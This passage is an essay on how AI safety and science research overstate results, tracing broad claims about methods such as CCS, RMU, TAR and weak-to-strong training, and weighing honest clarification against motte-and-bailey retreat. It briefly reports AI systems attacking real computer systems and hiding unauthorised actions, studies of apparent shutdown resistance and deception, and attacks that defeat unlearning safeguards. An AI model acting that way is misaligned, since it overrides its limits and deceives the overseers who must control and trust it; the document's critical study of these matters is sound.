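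Researchers can also fill a compulsory section with general disclaimers. Lantern's developers could write that "results may not generalise to other models or settings", which is true of every probe. Or they could write that they tested Lantern only on lies they had asked for, that a chatbot lying for its own reasons might not produce the same signal, and that nobody should use the 95% figure to estimate how many such lies Lantern would catch. From the second version, readers learn which conclusion not to draw and why they might have drawn it, and critics get something to test.

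The 2023 paper states both general and specific limitations. Burns and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how superhuman models will be built, which would fit any paper about such models. Their point about imitation is specific, because they identify a mechanism and say which way it would bias the results. If a future model turns out to copy its human supervisors' mistakes, they can fairly say they warned of it, but they gave no such warning about supervisors working with unfamiliar data.

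Even a specific caveat doesn't excuse a contradictory claim elsewhere in the paper, and TAR's abstract contradicts the caveat in its appendix. Burns and colleagues didn't contradict themselves so directly, but they could have added a clause to their abstract saying that the method recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap on ChatGPT preference data.

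## Whether the overclaim came from the paper or from its reception

Burns and colleagues left their main caveats out of the weak-to-strong abstract, so someone who read only the abstract could come away with a broader claim than someone who read the whole paper. The papers on most of the methods in earlier sections have the same problem. When a method fails, its developers can point to the caveat and critics can point to the title, but anyone can check the documents' dates to see where the broad claim first appeared.

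### Tracing a claim to its source

The first step is to write the refuted claim as a single sentence. People who skip it often argue about different claims. For example, the reply that the CCS paper never claimed to solve ELK doesn't address the claim its critics refuted.

The next step is to collect every dated version of the relevant documents and note the strongest wording in each, working outwards from the authors:

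1. The title
2. The abstract
3. The introduction, section headings and results
4. The limitations section and appendices
5. The authors' own posts and talks
6. The institution's announcement or press release
7. Forum posts and news stories
8. Later papers that cite the work

The overclaim came from the first document to state the claim as strongly as the version that failed. It also helps to note where the nearest qualification appears, because someone who reads only the abstract won't see one in an appendix.

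Judging how strong a claim is requires a scale, preferably one chosen before reading. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) used seven levels for claims about causes. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is near the bottom, "might increase" is in the middle, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. A scale for unlearning could run from "lowered the score on our test", through "makes the knowledge harder to reach", to "removes the knowledge".

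| Method | Where the broad claim first appeared | Nearest limit at the time |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Title and results headings of the paper | Abstract, with a fuller list in a post a week later |
| Injury classifier | Redwood's blog post and preprint abstract | A warning about error bars in the post |
| RLHF | Companies' reliance on it, more than any one sentence | OpenAI's 2022 post on its approach to alignment |
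| RMU | Launch announcement, then the body of the paper | Launch newsletter |
| TAR | Preprint abstract | Appendix |
| Defensive distillation | Discussion and conclusion of the paper | Discussion of untested attacks |
| Weak-to-strong training | Introduction of the paper | The same introduction |
| Anti-scheming training | OpenAI's post | Earlier in the same post |

In seven of the eight cases, the developers or their own organisation put the broad claim in writing. RLHF is the only unclear case, and none of the claims began with a journalist or a forum. These methods aren't a random sample, though, and critics are more likely to test a written claim. Every team also published a limit at about the same time, so it would be unfair to say that they hid what they knew, but they often put the stronger wording where more people would see it.

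### From the paper to the headline

Sumner and colleagues asked the same question about health research. They compared the wording of 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the wording of the papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed.

| | Advice to readers | Causes inferred from correlations | Animal or cell results applied to people |
|---|---|---|---|
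| Press releases that went further than the paper | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories that did so, if the release had | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News stories that did so, if the release had not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Exaggerated releases that got any coverage | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other releases that got any coverage | 52% | 50% | 43% |

Journalists therefore seem to have repeated exaggerations much more often than they invented them. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since press officers and reporters may have been independently tempted to exaggerate the same findings. It also uses each paper as its baseline, so it misses any overclaiming in the paper itself. The differences in coverage were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of exaggeration. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim got coverage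 more often than those without (69% versus 51%), though few releases had one.

Universities may be able to fix some of this. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), a later study by several of the same researchers, reports an improvement after the earlier work, though other things may also have changed in those years.

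### Generic sentences and machine summaries

A claim can also become broader without anyone adding a false statement. "Language models represent truth" is a generic, a sentence about a whole category that doesn't say how many members it covers. It claims much more than "A probe found a truth-like direction in most of the six models we tested." In a 2019 study, Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues looked for generics in 1,149 psychology articles. According to the summary quoted in *Recently in the sister blog* (2020), 89% of the articles used them to describe results, while 73% never mentioned the participants' race. The study also found that 1,578 online workers and undergraduates judged findings more important when the wording was generic, according to the same summary. TheScienceBreaker's *how scientists communicate* adds that the articles came from top journals in 2015 and 2016, so the habit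 isn't limited to weak journals.

Scientists may not realise how broadly others read generic conclusions. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each in generic, past-tense or hedged form, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applied, the past tense lowered ratings by about 0.36 and hedging by 0.30. Laypeople read generics more broadly than most scientists did. The language models gave the highest ratings, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would read generics more broadly than the models.

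Many people now get their science from language models, which may have access only to a paper's abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open-weight OpenAI model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section was more cautious than either the abstract or the conclusions. The ratings come from one model with no human check, which Thelwall defends by arguing that the question is how models read the text.

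In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked whether each had turned a limited conclusion into a generic claim, moved it from the past tense to the present, or made it into advice. For example, one abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

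Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. When asked simply to summarise them, Llama 3.3 gave 89 broad conclusions, ChatGPT-4o 65, DeepSeek 46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40. The increase for Claude was not statistically significant. Most of the models gave more broad conclusions when told to avoid inaccuracies, and DeepSeek's count rose to 87. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Some of these conclusions may well be true, since the study measured whether they departed from the source, not whether they were wrong.

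Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence, but the finding is based on a reading of selected answers, and the paper gives no rate. One answer stated that no randomised trials supported a shoulder operation but still concluded that the operation works.

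Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether doubts survive when a model compresses its own notes. Each of 60 claims came with the same qualification, either in brackets after the claim or on its own labelled line, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". Under tight word limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 14% of the bracketed versions and 30% of the labelled ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 41% and 56%. Making the bracketed note longer did not help. The word limits were much tighter than those of an ordinary summary, down to 12 words for eight notes, but the result suggests that authors should state a crucial limitation separately and label it as one. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, want AI tools to report how much they left out and whether a reader can recover it.

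### Names that promise the result

Authors are responsible for more than their explicit claims. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) object to what they call suggestive definitions, technical terms whose everyday meaning implies something that nobody has shown. "Reading comprehension", for example, once named a grand challenge for AI but came to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. A field can seem to make progress by giving an easier problem the name of an unsolved one.

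More accurate names were available for two of the methods in the table. "Contrast-consistent search" describes what the program does, but the paper's title describes it as discovering knowledge. In "Representation Misdirection for Unlearning", the first two words describe the procedure quite well, and the last describes the result the team hoped for. The team is partly excused because the field already called this kind of work "unlearning". Lipton and Steinhardt point out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later papers will confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

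They also criticise speculation that authors present as explanation. A well-known paper attributed the success of batch normalisation, a training technique, to reducing "internal covariate shift". The paper never defined this term precisely enough to test the explanation, and later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, but by then others were repeating it as fact. Burns and colleagues used more cautious wording to explain why CCS works, although their own comparison with simpler methods already gave reason to doubt their explanation.

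Lipton and Steinhardt include their own papers among the bad examples. They think peer-reviewed papers that describe AI systems in human terms are probably partly to blame for public confusion, though they don't hold researchers responsible for every misrepresentation.

### Readers who go further than the paper

Careful wording in a paper often doesn't prevent others from overstating its results. Lipton and Steinhardt credit one paper with limiting its claim of human-level performance to a particular image-classification task. Popular articles still described such systems as surpassing human abilities.

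Researchers also misread each other. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes how later papers misread an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, in the sense of how language relates to the world outside it. The argument doesn't predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions, but one later paper cited it for a claim about how particular models succeed at language tasks. Another cited it to motivate a new training technique that still used only text.

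Readers who badly want a solution are especially likely to overstate what a paper claims, as the enthusiasm for CCS suggests. Many of those readers could have checked the companion post, but it isn't reasonable to expect everyone who cites a paper to search for its authors' blog posts. Readers are most clearly at fault when they ignore a limit stated in the abstract or cite a paper for a claim it never made.

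### Correcting a flattering misreading

How much authors should do about a misreading depends on whether they invited it, whether they benefit from it, and what could happen if nobody corrects it. If a blogger calls Lantern a mind-reading machine, its developers can reasonably ignore the claim. If a company announces that Lantern will replace its human reviewers, the developers should say publicly that Lantern misses lies the chatbot wasn't instructed to tell, even if their paper already says so in an appendix.

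Authors don't have to pursue every exaggeration. One clear correction is probably enough if it appears where people find the original claim, as Redwood's did, and if they stop using the exaggerated version themselves. An unmarked change, like the one in TAR's abstract, is less helpful to readers who remember the old claim.

Software may also miss a correction published in a separate document. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that an AI research system searching the older psychology literature would find a coherent, positive account of ego depletion and could propose the idea again as promising. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but a notice attached to the original paper would make the mistake less likely.

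A strict duty to correct would take the most time from the people whose work attracts the most attention, and it might discourage researchers from publishing early ideas. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that it is better to break their rules than to leave an idea unshared. That supports publishing speculation, but a researcher can still label it as speculation.

Incentives mostly favor broad claims. Lipton reports from experience that media coverage attracts investors, who sometimes fund a start-up on the strength of a single paper. The same AI company may develop a safety method, announce it and sell the model it is meant to make safe, so a broad claim can also reassure customers. Non-profit laboratories have to convince funders that they are making progress on a large problem, and it is hard to win a grant by saying only that a method lowered a test score. It is hard to say how much this affected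 the wording in the eight cases.

Sumner and colleagues found no clear gain in coverage from exaggeration, so the reward for it may be smaller than people think, at least in the press. But readers in DeJesus's study judged findings more important when they were stated in generic terms, and reviewers and funders may well do the same. Funders could weaken this incentive by paying for follow-up tests or by making grants conditional on a plain statement of what a result doesn't show.

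### Overstating failure

Bowman is mainly concerned with the opposite error of implying that the best current systems are less capable than they are, which he calls underclaiming. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could make leading question-answering systems fail. The best system scored 39 out of 100 on the harder of two such tests. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

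Bowman also checked ten papers at a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which was released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance while a newer model of similar design scored 96%. He worries that companies which can see that their systems work will stop listening to researchers who deny it, even when those researchers are right about the harms. He also worries that society would be less prepared for more capable systems.

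He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. The rule applies only to failures, because developers deliberately preserve successes in the next generation of models and try to eliminate failures.

The problem has continued. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. They measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model on an index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, they had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and tested a model on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. About 52.5% of abstracts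 stated conclusions about "AI" in general. The study doesn't show that newer models would have passed the same tests. Similarly, Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests of machine summaries in March 2025, so their figures are weak evidence about later models.

Bowman's rule needs some adjustment for safeguards. A more capable model will usually answer more questions correctly, but there is no obvious reason why RMU should delete more of that model's knowledge. The attacks on RMU used small models, so they don't prove that unlearning fails everywhere, but a developer who wants to use RMU on a larger model still has to show that it works there.

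Researchers can also exaggerate how badly AI systems behave. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) look at studies that describe models as deceiving people or trying to preserve themselves. They distinguish between showing that a model does something, that this has harmful effects, and why it happens. In their view, studies often establish only the first but use words that readers take as establishing the third. For example, ambiguous instructions and a drive to finish the task turned out to explain much of the reported resistance to being shut down.

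Their own experiments suggest how uncertain some of the numbers are. They rescored a fixed set of answers from models that other researchers had made misbehave through narrow fine-tuning. Depending on the scoring model and the cut-off, between 3.7% and 12.9% of these answers counted as misaligned. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A similar rate after harmful training is therefore weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems.

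One objection is that demands for more evidence have delayed action before, for example on tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify action, and they would accept a simple demonstration of bad behaviour as a reason for monitoring or incident reporting. They want stronger evidence for restricting a model's release, and evidence about causes before anyone relies on a safety argument in untested conditions.

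## Telling honest clarification from a motte-and-bailey retreat

Most of the teams in these cases wrote the broad claim themselves, but narrowing it later isn't necessarily dishonest, because researchers often misjudge their own results and then correct themselves. An honest team and a team making a motte-and-bailey retreat would both write "we only ever showed that it works in this setting". According to *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of a theory and may exploit the ambiguity to accuse critics of misrepresenting it. Scientists whose critics really have misrepresented them make the same complaint. Readers can therefore learn very little from the reply alone and have to look at what the team did before and after it.

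### Five tests

A prior caveat is the easiest thing to check for, because that only means comparing dates. It counts for less if few readers would have seen it, or if it was too general to show that the team foresaw this particular failure.

A team's correction of the broad reading is more revealing if it came before the refutation, when that reading may still have been bringing in attention, recruits and money. Afterwards, the team is only giving up a claim it has already lost. Some people defend leaving the broad reading uncorrected. The forum post *mottes and baileys in ai discourse* discusses a public statement against building superintelligence. One commenter recommended showing television audiences the names of well-liked people who oppose building it next to the phrase "a rogue superintelligence might kill us all". Not everyone on the list believes that phrase, but the commenter thought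 that explaining this was usually a poor use of the audience's attention, and objected only to stating falsely that they all agreed. Following this advice avoids false statements, but many viewers will still come away believing that everyone on the list agrees with the phrase.

A team can also name what failed and amend the record. Suppose Lantern's developers write that "Lantern was designed for lies told on instruction". That may be true, but it doesn't tell a customer who relied on the broad claim that anything has changed. The customer would learn that if the developers wrote, "We wrote that Lantern detects deception, and it misses lies that nobody asked for". *authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly* criticises a related habit, in which defenders of a refuted claim say its author was only being sloppy and meant something else. The essay argues that this gives authors less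 reason to write clearly, since they can always clarify later, and that nobody can disprove a statement about what an author really meant.

The narrow claim should also make a prediction that could fail. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study in which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. The same standard works for narrowed claims. Before the next experiment, someone can ask the claim's supporters which result would make them give it up. If they can't name one, the claim is probably hard to refute only because it has so little content. This tests the claim's value more than anyone's honesty, since people can retreat dishonestly to a claim that is true and testable.

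Finally, a motte-and-bailey is complete only when the team returns to the broad claim, so readers have to keep checking the team's later papers, talks and funding applications. Reviving the claim is ordinary scientific argument if the team offers a new experiment, but otherwise the team is relying on readers to have forgotten the refutation.

### The cases compared

The table applies these tests to nine cases. It leaves out OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming training because nobody has refuted its main result.

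| Case | Prior caveat | Correction while the broad reading helped | Failure named, record amended | Prediction that could fail | Broad claim later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Yes, but the most important limits were only in a post | Yes, a week after the paper | No public reply to the critics | Future models will have few truth-like features; some evidence against | No sign of it |
| Injury classifier | Weak: "exploratory", with wide error bars | Yes, after four months | Yes, on the original post, but not in the conference paper | Better training would help; untested | Partly, in the conference paper |
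| RLHF | Yes, and explicit by 2022 | Partly: OpenAI stated the limit while calling RLHF its main alignment technique | Limit named, but no single claim to amend | Better methods would build on it; slow progress | Unclear, since companies kept relying on it |
| RMU | Clear on fine-tuning, hesitant on suppression | Partly: in the newsletter, not the announcement | Partly: some of the team helped publish a successful attack | It protects models behind an interface; failed against hand-written jailbreaks | No sign of it from the team |
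| TAR | Yes, in an appendix that the abstract contradicted | No | Number changed without a notice | It survives hundreds of steps; later tests count against this | "Thousands" has not returned |
| Defensive distillation | Yes, alongside a denial that an arms race would follow | No | Yes, ten months after the first attack | It stops two named attacks; held, but of little use | No |
| Weak-to-strong training | Yes, in the introduction but not the abstract | Partly: the announcement gave one of two main limits | Little to amend so far | Strong models may copy human errors; untested | No sign of it |
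| Ego depletion | No | No | Partly: Vohs conceded more than Baumeister | Better tasks would show it; failed. Longer tasks would; held | Yes, from Baumeister |
| Power posing | Partly: felt power was one of several results | No | Yes on hormones | Expansive poses make people feel more powerful than contractive ones; held | Yes, for behaviour |

The tests disagree most clearly about Redwood's injury classifier and TAR. If any prior caveat counted, TAR would pass and Redwood would barely pass. That seems backwards, because Redwood told readers that it had misled them, while TAR's readers had to compare two abstracts to find the change. A prior caveat is evidence of foresight, which an honest team can lack. A team can also foresee a problem and mention it where few people will look.

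The early-correction test is unfair to teams that believed their own broad claim. Burns knew that people might read too much into the CCS paper, so he was able to warn them. Papernot and colleagues seem to have expected distillation to hold up against other attacks, so they wouldn't have known there was anything to correct. Their "no" in that column is therefore weak evidence against them. A "no" is more serious when the documents show that the team knew its claim was too broad, as TAR's appendix does.

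Ego depletion has the most mixed record. Baumeister and Vohs had stated no caveat beforehand, and they admitted they had thought the effect was robust. But they then made the best prediction in the table, and Vohs ran the test and published the disappointing result. Up to 2021, this looked like an exemplary correction. It looks much less like one now that Baumeister has described ego depletion as perhaps the best-replicated finding in social psychology. He does cite a new experiment, but it supports only an effect of long tasks.

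The same difficulty arises with power posing. Cuddy cites studies for her renewed claims about behaviour, so deciding whether she has returned to the bailey means checking those studies, as Lakens did. This test often takes as much expertise as the original dispute, because it can require checking the evidence as well as comparing the old and new wording.

RLHF hardly fits the table because no single author made the broad claim and could later have corrected it. Companies made it mostly through their actions, and the people who stated the limits were often not the people selling the products.

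### Combining the evidence

Since no single test is decisive, it helps to ask how much each one should change a reader's mind. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any of the teams above. Suppose a reader starts with even odds between an honest clarification and a retreat. The reader then finds that the team had put the narrow claim in its abstract before anyone refuted the broad one. If 60% of honest teams would do this and only 10% of retreating teams would, the odds become

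1 × (0.6 / 0.1) = 6, or 6 to 1 in favour of honesty.

Next, the reader learns that a newspaper had exaggerated the result, that this helped the team raise money, and that the team said nothing. If 20% of honest teams would stay silent and 60% of retreating teams would, the odds fall to

6 × (0.2 / 0.6) = 2, or 2 to 1.

The probability that the clarification was honest is about 67%, which justifies neither confidence in its honesty nor an accusation of dishonesty.

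The prominence of the caveat matters a lot. If it had been in an appendix, the first pair of figures might be 0.6 and 0.4, because a retreating team loses very little by hiding a caveat there. The odds would then rise only to 1.5 to 1, and silence would lower them to 1 to 2. A return to the broad claim without new evidence would matter even more. If 5% of honest teams and 50% of retreating ones would do that, seeing it would change odds of 2 to 1 in favour of honesty to 5 to 1 against.

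Multiplying like this assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and they often aren't. A team with a clear caveat in its abstract may stay silent because it feels it has already corrected the newspaper. If half of such honest teams would stay silent, and 60% of retreating teams would, as before, silence lowers the odds only from 6 to 1 to 5 to 1. The reader's conclusion therefore depends heavily on guesses about how researchers normally behave, and there is little data on that.

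### What a narrower claim is worth

A more practical question is whether a team's requests have shrunk along with its claim. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a method is worth 100 if the broad claim is true and 5 if only the narrow one is. Before anyone tests it, the broad claim has a probability of 0.3, and there is a probability of 0.6 that only the narrow one is true. In the remaining 10% of cases, the method is worth nothing. Its expected value is

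0.3 × 100 + 0.6 × 5 = 33.

A critic then refutes the broad claim. That leaves the narrow claim with a probability of 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86, and the method is worth about

0.86 × 5 ≈ 4.3.

The method has lost 87% of its value, although the narrow claim is almost as likely to be true as before. The narrow claim also holds whenever the broad claim does, so its probability was 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and it is now about 0.86. Even proving the narrow claim would raise the method's value only to 5. A proponent who says "we only ever claimed the narrow version" but still asks for the same staff, money and attention has not accepted the result.

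The proponent could reply that the value lies in an improved version. This is a fair argument, and RLHF's supporters made one like it. But for the method to be worth 33 again, the next version would need a 30% chance of making the broad claim true, the same chance people gave the original before it failed. The proponent therefore has to explain why the failure shouldn't make anyone less optimistic about the next attempt. Redwood's list of training mistakes was such an explanation.

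How far the expected value falls also depends on how much the narrow claim is worth. If it were worth 30 instead of 5, the expected value would start at 48 and fall to about 26, so a team could reasonably ask for about half of what it had before. Lantern would be in this position if customers mostly needed to catch lies told on instruction. For tamper resistance, 5 seems closer, because an attacker who can run 500 fine-tuning steps can usually run 1,000.

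A funder can do this calculation without deciding whether the team was honestly clarifying its claim or retreating from it, and can ask the team what it now thinks the work is worth.

### A change announced as a change

Anthropic's interpretability team publicly announced a change in its priorities in December 2026. Lindsey begins the announcement with the team's old aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and writes that priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. He concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. He also gives reasons unrelated to failure, including the unwritten reasoning of newer models. He adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so the team now spends much of its time investigating why.

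Nobody had refuted a particular paper here, so some of the tests don't apply, but the announcement does well on the others. Its first sentence states the old aim, so readers don't have to reconstruct it from earlier documents. The new aim comes with a rough deadline, since the team expects much of its work to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, or by about June 2028. "Affect safety" is vague enough that the team could probably claim success on modest evidence, but outsiders can at least ask whether the work has had that effect. Lindsey also limits the new claim from the start. He says that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic uses in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

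Most importantly, the team redirected its own work rather than lowering its ambitions only in writing. Lindsey cites both urgent new needs and the difficulty of the original goal, and the two explanations are compatible, although a suspicious reader might still think that the talk of new needs makes the admission of difficulty easier to miss. Google DeepMind's team had been similarly direct a year earlier, when Nanda, Smith and colleagues called their change a "strategic pivot".

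An announcement like this is easier to write than a correction, because a team can drop an aim without admitting that any earlier statement was wrong. It also doesn't settle which earlier results still hold, so someone who relied on a particular claim about what a model's features mean would need a separate correction.

The old aim of full explanation still has defenders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and thinks the outlook for interpretability may be far better than feared. If Anthropic's team later returned to full explanation because of evidence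 like this, it would be changing its mind rather than returning to the bailey. Returning to the old claims without mentioning what it had written in 2026 would look much worse.

### Objections to the charge

An apparent retreat may instead be different people defending different claims. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes a hypothetical online argument in which some people sincerely defend a bold claim, others sincerely defend a modest one, and others defend slight variations of each. To an opponent, this feels exactly like a motte-and-bailey, although nobody has changed position. The post acknowledges that it has no solution.

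This objection has little force when applied to a single paper. Everyone who signed the TAR paper is responsible for both its abstract and its appendix, even if different co-authors drafted them. The objection is much stronger when applied to a field or a movement. Nobody can fairly hold Christiano responsible for every company that overstated what RLHF did, or Vohs for Baumeister's later essays.

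Groups can also deliberately have some members make the bold claim and others the modest one. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* gives the example of Finnish political parties, whose youth organisations often make more radical claims than the parties themselves. The writer thinks this is probably partly deliberate and partly because young people are more radical, and that a party benefits when nobody can tell which. A commenter suggests checking whether the moderate person will say publicly, in front of their own side, that the bold claim is false. Burns came close to doing this when he listed, for the alignment researchers most excited about CCS, what the paper didn't show. *mottes and baileys in ai discourse* suggests that people who propose a simple statement should also be open about the larger claim they hope it will support. A research team could do this in two sentences,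 one for what it has shown and one for what it hopes to show.

A more serious objection is that critics can make the motte-and-bailey charge against any correction. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes a conversation about the online rationalist community. Someone says its members base all their thinking on explicit calculation. The writer offers links to articles in which members recommend using emotion and intuition as well, and the other person answers that those are just the motte. Every moderate statement then counts as further evidence of the trick, so nothing could refute the accuser's view. Popper made the same complaint about the defenders of failed theories.

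Accusers can avoid this by stating beforehand what would clear the team. They might accept a dated caveat in the abstract, or a notice on the original paper followed by two years in which the broad claim doesn't reappear. If they can't name anything, they should keep to the narrower complaint that the abstract was wrong, which usually matters more.

The charge might also discourage researchers from correcting their claims, if every correction invites an accusation of bad faith. Some evidence of how people react comes from *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016), in which 4,786 American adults rated an imaginary scientist who had published an interesting result, then rated the same scientist again after various later events. The table gives the changes in rating as Cohen's d.

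| What happened next | Perceived ability | Perceived ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The scientist failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The scientist failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The scientist moved on without following it up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

People judged scientists to be about as able after a published failure as after a success, and more ethical. When someone else failed to replicate a scientist's result, the scientist's reputation improved if they agreed that the result might be wrong, and suffered most if they criticised the replication. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though they were more forgiving of scientists who simply moved on.

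Ebersole and colleagues also give the real example of the psychologist Matthew Vess. After two attempts to reproduce one of his findings failed, the journal's editor invited him to write a rejoinder. He declined, wrote that he was dismayed by the failures, and called his critics' interpretation fair and reasonable.

Researchers may also worry more than they need to. McKelvey's *Scientist’s reputation may not crumble when research is scrutinized, study says* describes a study in which researchers estimated how much an irreproducible result would damage a career. They consistently expected more damage to their own careers than to a colleague's.

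None of this fully answers the objection. The surveys asked people to rate imaginary scientists, not to decide whom to hire, and the researchers surveyed by Ebersole and colleagues thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results. The Association for Psychological Science's *right side of wrong* recalls that when reformers challenged some of psychology's most influential studies, the original researchers found their reputations "bruised if not battered". The surveys also measured reactions to an admission alone, without critics calling it a trick. It therefore seems wise to make the motte-and-bailey charge only when the broad claim has been made again, and to publicly credit corrections like Redwood's.

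The last objection, that nobody can observe motives, is correct. People can switch between a bold claim and a modest one without noticing. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* reports doing this privately far more often than is comfortable and describes the feeling of switching as very faint. A research team under pressure to defend two years of work could easily do the same, and its members would be sincere in saying they had always meant the modest claim.

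Most decisions don't depend on why a claim was narrowed. A company deciding whether to rely on TAR needs to know how much fine-tuning the safeguard survives, whatever the reason for the change from "thousands" to "hundreds". Honesty matters more when someone has to decide how far to trust the team's next abstract before anyone has tested the method. Even then, the team's record of marking its corrections is a better guide than a guess about its motives.
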